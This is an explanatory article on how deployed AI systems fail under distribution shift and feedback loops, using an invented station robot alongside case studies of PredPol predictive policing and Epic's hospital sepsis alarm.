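# Robustness of AI systems and robots that serve the public: distribution shift and feedback loops

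## Distribution shift, feedback loops and graceful degradation explained

Robustness, in computing, is the degree to which a system keeps performing well when its environment or task changes. *Algorithmic Robustness* (Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues, 2023) splits every application into a system, a task and an environment. For a driverless car, the task is a trip to some address, and the environment is the roads, traffic and weather. The car is robust to the extent that it still drives safely and finds its way when, say, a large construction site opens along the route. Robustness is mostly comparative, because some changes make the task harder for any system, even a theoretically optimal one.

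For AI systems that serve the public, a large part of the environment is people. They go on strike, catch new diseases, crowd into one place, and change their habits once they notice how a machine works.

In this invented example, a railway station has an information robot in its concourse. All figures about the station and the robot are also made up. When travellers speak to the robot, a model turns the sound into an answer, such as a departure time or the way to the lifts. Engineers built the model from *training data*, in this case a year of recorded questions, each paired with the answer that a clerk judged right. The railway then put the robot in the concourse, which began its *deployment*, the period in which a system does its job for real people, with no clerk checking each answer.

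*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. It can exist from the first day of use. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used samples from university students instead. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or physical activity and still be useless for real patients.

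Testing can miss the problem. The same chapter describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars whose developers trained it partly on images from a game engine. It did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture.

### Three ways the data can change

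X is the input (what the traveller says) and Y is the correct answer. P(X) is how often each input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is correct, and P(Y|X) is the probability that Y is the correct answer to a given X.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a new ferry line brings travellers whose accents are rare in the model's training recordings, but the timetable and platform numbers don't change.

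*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the way people ask when they need a particular answer, stays the same. Suppose two towns on the line, Westham and Westholm, sound identical over the noise of the concourse. In the training year, 90% of the travellers who asked for either town wanted Westham, so the model learned to interpret the sound as Westham and was right 90% of the time. On the day of a football match in Westholm, the proportions reverse. People pronounce the names as before, but the same rule is now right only 10% of the time.

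*Concept shift* is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input has a different right answer. The right answer to "When is my train?" is normally "14:10 from platform 4", but during a strike it is "Your train is cancelled, and a replacement bus leaves from the car park."

The boundaries between these shifts are less clear than the formulas suggest. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), which sets out all three, calls the difference between covariate shift and label shift "subtle". As a rule of thumb, *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests assuming covariate shift where X causes Y and label shift where Y causes X, as when a model predicts diseases from the symptoms they cause. Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what engineers include in the input. If they connect the robot to the railway's live feed of cancellations, X includes the cancellation, and the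 strike becomes a change in the inputs. The model may cope with that quite well, provided its training data contained cancelled trains.

Without such a feed, concept shift is the hardest of the three to notice. The textbook's extreme case is a classifier of cats and dogs in a world where the two labels swap overnight and the pictures stay the same. Nobody could detect the swap from the pictures alone. Likewise, an engineer who looks only at the robot's incoming questions could see "when is my train?" at its usual frequency all morning, while every answer was wrong. (Statistical tests for shift compare samples of data, so they are subject to this limit too.)

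A system can also get worse without any of its skills changing, simply because hard cases become more common. Say the robot answers 95% of ordinary questions correctly and 60% of questions about disruption. In a normal month, disruption accounts for 5% of the questions:

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

On a bad day it accounts for half:

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 77.5%

The model is the same in both lines, but the share of wrong answers more than triples, from 6.75% to 22.5%. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this pattern sub-population shift. The data come from several groups, and each group keeps its own distribution while the groups' shares of the data change. A railway that bought the robot because it was "93% accurate" relied on an average weighted by the groups' shares in a quiet month.

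The 77.5% is probably optimistic, too, because the 60% may not hold during a real strike, when the right answers may change by the hour. Jensen and colleagues warn that systems built on modern machine learning can have performance "cliffs", where accuracy collapses with little warning, and that such systems can be "confidently wrong". The station robot would announce a cancelled 14:10 train in the same voice as one that is running. A human clerk also does worse in a strike, though, so the fair test is how much more the robot's performance drops than the clerk's.

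### Shifts from outside, shifts from the system itself

The strike, the ferry line and the football match are all cases of *external shift*, a distribution shift whose cause lies outside the system. *Self-induced shift* comes from the system's own outputs. For example, if the robot sends everybody to the west staircase because it is the quickest, the staircase gets crowded and is no longer the quickest.

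Researchers call a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the term into machine learning from the social sciences. Its main example is a bank whose model gives a loan applicant a high risk of default. The bank therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts similarly influence traffic.

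Most real shifts mix the two causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture as a formula:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

θ is the model's internal settings, and D_t(θ) is the data at time t if that model is in use. D(θ) is the part of the data that responds to the model, P_t is the part that would have changed anyway, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to P_t. The shift is entirely external when α_t = 1 and entirely caused by the model when α_t = 0.

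The mixture matters because engineers usually respond to both kinds of shift by *retraining*, or fitting the model again on data gathered since deployment. After an external shift, the new data reflect a changed world, but after a self-induced shift they partly reflect the model's own effects, and the retrained model will produce new ones. Perdomo and colleagues compare the usual practice to a cat and mouse game. Mathematically, whether it ever settles depends on how strongly people respond to the model and how erratically the rest of the world moves.

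A *feedback loop* occurs when a system's outputs change people or data, and those changes then alter its later outputs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. In a self-reinforcing loop, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies. In a self-correcting loop, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. Records of self-correcting loops make successful warnings look like mistakes, because the predicted event did not happen.

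At the station, a self-reinforcing loop can start when the robot understands some accents less well than others. Suppose 1,000 people use the robot each day, 800 native speakers who get a right answer 95% of the time and 200 non-native speakers who get one 70% of the time. That makes 900 right answers, or 90%. If 150 of the non-native speakers give up and queue at the counter instead, the robot's log holds 850 questions and 795 right answers, or 93.5%. Measured accuracy has gone up because most of the people it served worst have left. If engineers then retrain the model on the log, non-native speakers supply about 6% of the examples instead of 20%, so the model is likely to get worse for them, and more of them leave.

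Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, describe this loop for home voice assistants and note that it may be hard to detect from the remaining data. They also simulated a related loop on an online platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size. Users left when the platform had nothing to recommend to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 members to 89. Because the simulation assumed these patterns of leaving and joining, it can't be used to estimate how fast this happens on a real platform, but it shows that a group can nearly vanish without anyone deciding to exclude it.

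The staircases make a self-correcting loop. Every ten minutes 1,000 travellers arrive, and without advice 600 take the west stairs and 400 the east. The robot counts the travellers on each staircase and recommends whichever was emptier in the previous ten minutes. If 100 travellers follow the advice to go east, the split becomes 500 and 500, as intended. If 300 follow it, the west stairs carry 300 and the east stairs 700, so the robot recommends west. Then 300 travellers who would have gone east go west instead, and the west stairs carry 900, far more than the 600 they would carry without the robot. The next advice is east again, and the crowd keeps swinging between the two staircases for as long as the robot gives advice.

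Every recommendation in that example pushed against the existing crowding, but the result was still unstable because the response was too strong and the count was ten minutes old. Pagan and colleagues point out that a balancing loop does not guarantee stability, and that a reinforcing loop can level off when something limits it. They prefer to ask whether a loop settles, where it settles, and whether that outcome is desirable. In another of their simulations, a feedback loop removed a bias because each round brought in better measurements of a group whose interest the system had underestimated.

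### Why people make an unstable environment

Conditions in a station can change faster than anyone can gather data about them. For example, a union might announce a strike at 5:00 a.m. and the first commuters might ask about it at 5:30, but the clerk's corrected answers, which engineers might use to retrain the model, would arrive days later.

People also learn how a system behaves and adapt to it. Suppose the robot gives taxi vouchers to stranded travellers who say they missed the last connection. Within a week or so, word gets around, and many travellers say this whether or not it is true. Dive into Deep Learning gives a similar example, in which a lender's model associates Oxfords with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, every applicant soon wears Oxfords without becoming any more creditworthy. Learning can also cause a helpful shift, as when travellers discover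 that the robot copes better with short phrases and start using them.

One event can also affect many people and many machines at the same time, so the harm from failures depends on whether they happen together as well as on how often they happen. Suppose the railway has one robot in each of 100 stations, each robot is out of order on one day in a hundred, and five spare attendants can each stand in for a broken robot. If the faults are independent, an average of one robot is out per day, and more than five are out together only about once in five years, so there are nearly always enough attendants. If the faults have a common cause, such as a faulty software update, all 100 robots might fail on one day in a hundred and none on the other days. The average is still one failure per day, but when the robots fail, 95 stations have neither a robot nor an attendant.

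The event that causes the failures often affects the backup too. A strike makes the robot's answers wrong, fills the concourse with people who have questions, and may leave the ticket counter empty, all at once. Copies of one model also make the same errors, so a hundred copies may send every traveller to the same closed platform and create a crowd there, whereas a hundred clerks would make different mistakes.

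Some engineering definitions allow for only one fault at a time. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) cite one that requires a system to keep operating despite "any single failure". They require their own definitions to work for any number of concurrent faults.

### Degrading gracefully, and why stopping may not be safe

Engineers design and test a machine for certain *operating conditions*. For automated vehicles, these are called the *operational design domain* and might include particular streets, speeds and weather. A machine used in public will eventually encounter other conditions, so its designers have to decide how it should fail.

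*Graceful degradation* means losing function step by step while staying safe and useful, instead of failing all at once. In a strike, the station robot could stop answering questions about individual trains but still give directions to the lifts, the toilets and the replacement bus. If its speech recognition also failed, it could still show a notice directing people to the counter. Stolte and colleagues found that automotive writers use *fail-operational* for a system that keeps its function despite a fault, *fail-degraded* for one that keeps a reduced function, and *fail-safe* for one that enters a defined safe condition. But the writers' definitions overlapped and contradicted each other enough that Stolte and colleagues proposed their own taxonomy.

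A *fallback* is what a system does, or who takes over, when it cannot do its normal task. One kind is *abstention*, in which the system declines to decide a case and passes it to a person or another procedure ("please ask at the counter"). Another is *remote assistance*, in which people at a distance answer a machine's questions or advise it, without necessarily steering it. The fallback is often triggered by a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that watches a system in use and signals when its behaviour or inputs look wrong. Performing the fallback is a separate ability from doing the task. The European vocabulary project FAME notes in *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) that a system able to do all of the driving within its domain may be unable to perform the fallback.

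A *safe state* is a condition in which a machine can remain without endangering anyone. What counts as safe depends on the situation. The station robot is generally safe when it is standing still and switched off in its usual corner. But if the fire alarm sounds while the robot is rolling through the main exit, and its software responds to the unfamiliar noise by stopping, the heavy robot will block the way for several hundred people trying to leave.

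Road vehicles have the same problem at higher speed. Their counterpart to the safe state is the *minimal risk condition*, and definitions differ on whether it means a stop. In January 2020 the British standards body BSI defined it as a state that minimises the likelihood of a collision (*Minimal risk condition*, 2020), but by June the wording had become a "stable, stopped condition". A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that where the vehicle stops matters a great deal, and suggests a hierarchy from an active traffic lane, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department.

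The commentary also separates the stop that a vehicle *can* achieve from the one that people should *expect* of it. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane is the best that any driver, human or automated, could do. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the automated system may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so it stops in the lane too. On the commentary's account this second stop is a failure, because the car itself could still have reached the shoulder. Without the distinction, a minimal risk condition is whatever the system happens to manage, and then no system can ever fail to reach one. The commentary admits a practical difficulty, which is that nobody has a clean line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle. (Is a brake actuator part of the driver or part of the car?)

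In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier, the engineering society SAE had proposed in *ADS* (2026) a change to the draft regulations' list of events that must be reported. The list included a vehicle's failure to reach its minimal risk condition when needed. According to SAE, the draft required no report when a vehicle reached that condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and it did not define an unsafe place.

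## Predictive policing in Oakland

Place-based predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crimes are likely to occur, so that police can patrol there. It grew out of *hot spots policing*, in which departments map recent crimes and send extra officers to the places with the most. PredPol was one of the first predictive products. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, derived it from an algorithm for earthquake aftershocks and released it in 2011, according to an investigation by the news organisation The Markup (2021).

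### From recorded incidents to patrols

PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side, each about the size of a city block, and forecasts a crime rate for every box. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λ(t) is the predicted rate at time t, μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over the earlier incidents recorded in the box, at times tᵢ. Each incident raises the forecast for a while. θ sets how many follow-up crimes an incident adds in total, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Take a box with 0.05 burglaries a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 per day (all invented numbers). A burglary yesterday adds about 0.027, so the forecast rises to 0.077, and after ten days the addition has shrunk to 0.011. Officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts.

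The formula uses only the record of incidents, not race or income. Residents report some incidents, and officers discover others in the places they patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same number of drug deals each week, and each patrol notices one. If ten patrols go to the first neighbourhood and two to the second, police will record five times as many deals in the first.

This is *selective observation*, in which a system receives outcomes only from the places or people it acted on. It affects many other systems. Ensign and colleagues mention hiring software, which gets feedback only about people who were hired, and Fybish and Susnjak mention lenders, whose later data may include only the loans they approved. In policing, patrols can cause a self-induced shift in the record even if they don't change crime itself.

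### The Oakland simulation

In the best-known study of this problem, *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The city did not use the software, and the study's forecasts did not affect where officers went.

They chose drug crime because an independent measure of it exists. They built a synthetic population, an artificial set of residents that matches Oakland's demographics, and combined it with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. The estimated rate of use was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, than in the areas outside them. The residents of these clusters were largely non-white and poor.

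Lum and Isaac then had the algorithm make a forecast for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged squares already over-represented in police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

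Those forecasts came from Oakland's actual records, with no feedback loop, so the disparity shows only that a skewed record produces skewed forecasts. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which every flagged location yielded 20% more recorded crimes, and those extra crimes entered the data for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates of flagged and unflagged locations then widened over time, compared with a run without the extra crimes. The 20% was an unmeasured assumption about how patrols behave.

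One objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. Lum answered it in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that uses statistics to study human rights violations. She argued that most drug use happens indoors, and about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. The remaining incidents, such as dealing, could well be more concentrated than users' homes. The survey map is therefore a rough guide, but it would have to be very wrong to explain a 200-fold gap.

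PredPol's makers objected on different grounds, saying that they did not predict drug crime at all. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, told the news site Mic, for its article *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The company instead used reports of crimes such as assault, robbery and car theft. In effect, it accepted that drug records are unreliable but denied that the finding applied to other crimes. Lum responded that reports also vary from place to place, depending on the level of police attention and residents' willingness to call.

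### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues wanted to know when such a loop must occur in any city. They used a *Pólya urn*, a standard probability model in which an urn holds coloured balls. The policing version has two areas, A and B, and one officer. Each ball represents a recorded incident, red for A and black for B.

1. Every day, the officer draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back.
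2. The officer patrols the area of that colour, so an area with 70% of the record gets a patrol on 70% of days.
3. If the patrol finds a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. If it finds none, the urn stays as it was.

The first version makes two simplifying assumptions: officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the public reports nothing.

Even if both areas have the same crime rate, the record may not approach an even split. The share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. With 10 balls of each colour at the start, the final share is about equally likely to be above or below 50%, and 95% of the time it lies between 29% and 71%. An officer who instead chose between the areas by tossing a coin would eventually learn that their crime rates were equal.

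If the rates differ, the urn ends up at an extreme. In this invented example, patrols find crime on 12% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B, and each area starts with 10 recorded incidents. An allocation proportional to crime would give A 0.12 / 0.22 = 54.5% of the patrols. But A gains balls at a rate proportional to 0.12 times its own count, and B at a rate proportional to 0.10 times its count. On average, therefore, each 1% of growth in B's count comes with 1.2% of growth in A's:

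A = 10 × (B / 10)^1.2

| Incidents recorded in B | Incidents recorded in A | A's share of the record | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 158 | 61% | about 2,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,512 | 72% | about 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 39,811 | 80% | about 430,000 |

Because area A has a higher crime rate, police find more crime on each visit there, and finding more crime leads them to visit more often. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of visits going to the area with the higher rate approaches 100% over time, even if the rates are 11% and 10%.

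"Eventually" can be a long time, however. At one visit a day, the last row of the table is more than a thousand years away. A police force making 100 visits a day would reach the second row in three weeks and the last in about 12 years. The proof establishes where the process ends, and a department that changes its software every few years might never get near that point. (With so few incidents at the start, chance could also push a real record well away from the average path in the table.)

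Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model for 1,000 simulated days on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, gradually dropping old incidents because PredPol uses a limited window of data. They paired the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7. The first area accounted for 99% of the pair's drug crime in police records but 61% in the survey estimates. The simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first area rather than correcting the record.

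### Discounting what frequent patrols find

The proposed correction changes the data without changing the forecasting software. When a patrol discovers a crime in one area, the department adds it to the record with a probability equal to the other area's chance of getting the patrol. If police go to A 90% of the time, the department randomly drops 90% of the incidents they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B.

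Suppose that in the example A has reached 80% of the record. Of the next 100 visits, 80 go to A and find 9.6 crimes on average, and 20 go to B and find 2. The correction keeps 20% of the finds in A and 80% of those in B:

A: 9.6 × 20% = 1.92

B: 2 × 80% = 1.60

A's share of the new entries is 1.92 / 3.52 = 54.5%, which is the proportionate figure. As these entries accumulate, A's share of the record moves towards that figure. Statisticians use the same idea in surveys, where they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

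When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs, the forecasts fluctuated around the right ratio. Without it, they varied wildly between runs and did not converge on that ratio. Even the corrected forecasts were noisy, no doubt partly because the correction discards data.

The correction only removes the effect of how *often* police visit. It assumes that officers who arrive in an area find crime there at the true rate. If they search people more aggressively in a flagged area, each visit yields more incidents, and the method cannot discount the excess. The correction also requires some visits to every area, since an area with no patrols has no discovered incidents to reweight (random patrols could supply them). The target is also a policy choice. Ensign and colleagues assume that each area's share of the police should match its share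 of the crime, which a city might reject if it thought that patrols did more harm in some places than in others.

### Reports from the public

Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and police on the scene report about 6%, according to rough figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024). Residents can call from an area whether or not an officer is there, so their reports keep the record closer to actual crime.

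Ensign and colleagues adapt the urn model to this case. If discovered and reported incidents carry equal weight, and reports arrive at the true crime rates, their equations give A a long-run share of about 57% in the 12% and 10% example, which is fairly close to the proportionate 54.5% and far from 100%. They stress that reports alone do not remove the error, and that it grows with the difference between the areas' crime rates. A department also has the most reason to want forecasts when that difference is large. Still, for a crime that victims usually report, the loop is much weaker than one might infer from the Oakland drug simulation.

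Crime reports are also biased. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked about 10,000 residents whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. They trained a PredPol-like model on victims' reports alone. Predicted hot spots shifted from districts with high crime and low reporting to districts with the same or less crime, where more victims called the police. This shift did not require feedback. It is hard to predict whom it would harm in a given city, because the American research they review does not consistently find less reporting in poorer neighbourhoods.

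Defenders of predictive policing also argue that the loop corrects itself, because patrols are meant to prevent crime. If an officer's presence deters burglars, the next forecast for that box falls and the patrols move on. The field evidence is mixed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Pittsburgh that reported a 34% drop in serious violent crime in temporary hot spots and a 24% drop in chronic ones, and a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime.

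Pittsburgh's police made only four arrests in about 20,000 hot spot patrols, so the patrols can hardly have added many new arrests to the data. According to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the researchers there also chose, with this feedback problem in mind, to predict offences whose reporting depends less than most on police presence. But Shreveport's model included the number of juvenile arrests in the previous six months, so PredPol's assurance about arrest data does not hold for every system.

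### The Los Angeles trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied arrests by real officers. The researchers, who included founders of PredPol, used data from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers in each division got a map with 20 boxes to patrol when they had time. The map was chosen at random from two versions, one made by the algorithm and one by a human analyst, and the officers did not know which they had. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

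The racial composition of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions were about the same, but there were roughly twice as many inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, with an increase from 33 to 61 in Foothill, from 34 to 57 in North Hollywood (adjusted for the number of days) and from 102 to 208 in Southwest. The algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were lower in Foothill and not significantly different in the other two divisions.

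This is good evidence that, for these property crimes, switching from analysts to software did not cause a large and immediate change in who got arrested. It can't support much more than that:

- Box arrests were only about 3% of all arrests on the analysts' days and 6% on the algorithm's, so the division-wide comparison mostly concerns arrests made elsewhere.
- The counts inside the boxes are small. Black people's share of box arrests rose from 70% to 76% in Southwest and from 2 in 33 to 9 in 61 in Foothill, and stayed at 26% in North Hollywood. The trial could not distinguish a moderate increase from chance.
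- The comparison was with analysts, who may have sent officers to over-policed areas themselves. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether arrests were biased under both methods.
- Arrests leave out most contact with police. The researchers had too little data to exclude a rise in stops and searches, though they thought it improbable.

The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between algorithm days and analyst days, so if one day's patrols distorted the crime record, the distortion would affect both methods on the following days. Testing for a loop would require separate areas that each used one method for a long time.

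### Evidence from real forecasts, and from 2026

The Markup obtained PredPol's predictions after Gizmodo found them on an unsecured server. The analysis covered more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In general, the neighbourhoods that the software targeted most had larger shares of Black and Latino residents than their jurisdictions as a whole, and those it targeted least had larger shares of white residents. The software made these forecasts for real police departments and did not use the drug records that had made the Oakland study easy to dismiss.

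How police used the forecasts is much less clear. Only 11 departments supplied usable arrest data, and in those, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had made a prediction that day. If officers mostly ignored the maps, the feedback loop would have been weak. Some of the targeted neighbourhoods may well have had more burglaries, so the disparity alone does not prove that the forecasts were wrong. When The Markup asked about a 2018 study that had found a way to make the patrols more equal, PredPol's chief executive said that the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

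*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compares PredPol's algorithm with an older method, hot spots mapping, by simulating 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It tests two versions of hot spots mapping, one using a month of crime history and one using at least a year. The eight scenarios vary the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the public reports any crime.

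Hot spots mapping produced feedback loops too. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods. But the distribution of police across neighbourhoods grew more unequal in all eight scenarios under PredPol, compared with six under mapping with a month of data and three under mapping with the longer history. A city that compared the methods for a few weeks might therefore choose PredPol despite its worse long-term trend.

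The direction of the bias also varied. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol's algorithm used only records of aggravated assault, and towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. The growth in racial bias sometimes paused or reversed as the pattern of real crime changed, unlike the steady drift in the urn model. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crime as all crime, gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, and left out deterrence, so their simulation could not reproduce the problem found in Bogotá or the benefit claimed in Pittsburgh.

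Some departments had dropped PredPol by then. Mic reported in 2016 that police in Richmond, California, did not renew their contract because they could find no evidence that it worked. The Los Angeles predictions in The Markup's data end in April 2020. Baltimore's police began using predictive tools around 2018. Semsar and colleagues write that they did so without first estimating how the tools would behave there over the long term.

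## Hospital sepsis alarms during the pandemic and after retraining

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software that scans patients' records and warns staff of possible sepsis. One of the most common alarms is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

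The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explained in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percent chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. His hospital set the alarm threshold at 6, so a nurse may get an alert about a patient who, by the model's estimate, has a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time. A low threshold makes sense if missing a case is much worse than checking a patient unnecessarily, but then a small rise in everyone's scores can set off many extra alerts.

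### The first weeks of COVID-19

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 because nurses reported that there were too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) used the episode to explain distribution shift to doctors in their letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*.

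One likely cause was a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* describes. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of a virus. This is a concept shift, because the same reading now had a different meaning. There was also a covariate shift, because hospitals cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

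In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured how the number of alerts changed. They collected the model's scores at 24 hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, and aligned the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day.

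| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after | Five weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 | 6,536 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | 1,504 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 23% |

Having fewer patients can explain only part of this rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the second column would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of only 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, has to come from the 410 additional alerts per day, and so from patients who were sicker, or whom the model scored as more likely to have sepsis, than the patients of the month before.

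The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so the increase may have been justified or spurious. Finlayson and colleagues regarded the Michigan alerts as spurious, but more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so an accurate alarm would probably have gone off more often too. Wong and colleagues add that even correct alerts may not have helped much, since many hospitals' procedures for responding to them assume a bacterial infection. Whether or not the alerts are correct, nurses on an understaffed ward full of COVID-19 patients have reason to want the alarm off.

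Slower external shifts can do less damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients admitted between 2017 and 2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with patients from its own period. This noticeable loss built up over most of a decade, so a hospital that checks its model once a year has time to respond. In 2020, by contrast, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled within weeks.

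### A weak alarm before the pandemic

The Epic model performed poorly even before the pandemic. Another study by Andrew Wong's group at Michigan used 2018 and 2019 records from nearly 30,000 patients and almost 40,000 hospital stays, and found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients, yet it identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis a clinician had missed (MedCity News, 2021). The researchers called its accuracy "substantially worse" than Epic had claimed.

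The 7% matters more than the two-thirds because an alarm helps only if it alerts staff to something they don't already know. This one rarely found a case of sepsis that staff had not already flagged. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which may help explain why, since a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already.

Later work measured how much the model depended on such clues. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a comment on medical AI, reports that the model's performance was 87% at first, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably *AUROC* values. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, and a coin toss would get 50%. That reading fits the University of Michigan's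 *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), which says the model did no better than a coin toss on data collected before tests or treatment.

A model that relies on clinicians' behaviour is also exposed to shifts in that behaviour. If a hospital tells its doctors to order antibiotics later, or to order blood cultures for everyone, the model's scores change even if patients are just as sick as before.

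### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The second combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

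*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Patients developed sepsis during 7,401 of these visits. Only the new version set off alarms, while the old one calculated its scores in the background. The researchers set the alert threshold at each site so that the alarm would catch 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

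| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, lowest and highest site | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of alerted patients who developed sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The improvement held up when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.90. The typical warning came two to ten hours before the onset of sepsis, depending on the site.

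But the sites differed a great deal. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many or too few alerts. The model did worst at the two systems made up only of large specialist centres, whose patients are more complex and more often develop sepsis late in their stay. The analysis left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients because they became septic in the first hour without a blood count, when the model has no reliable score. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours.

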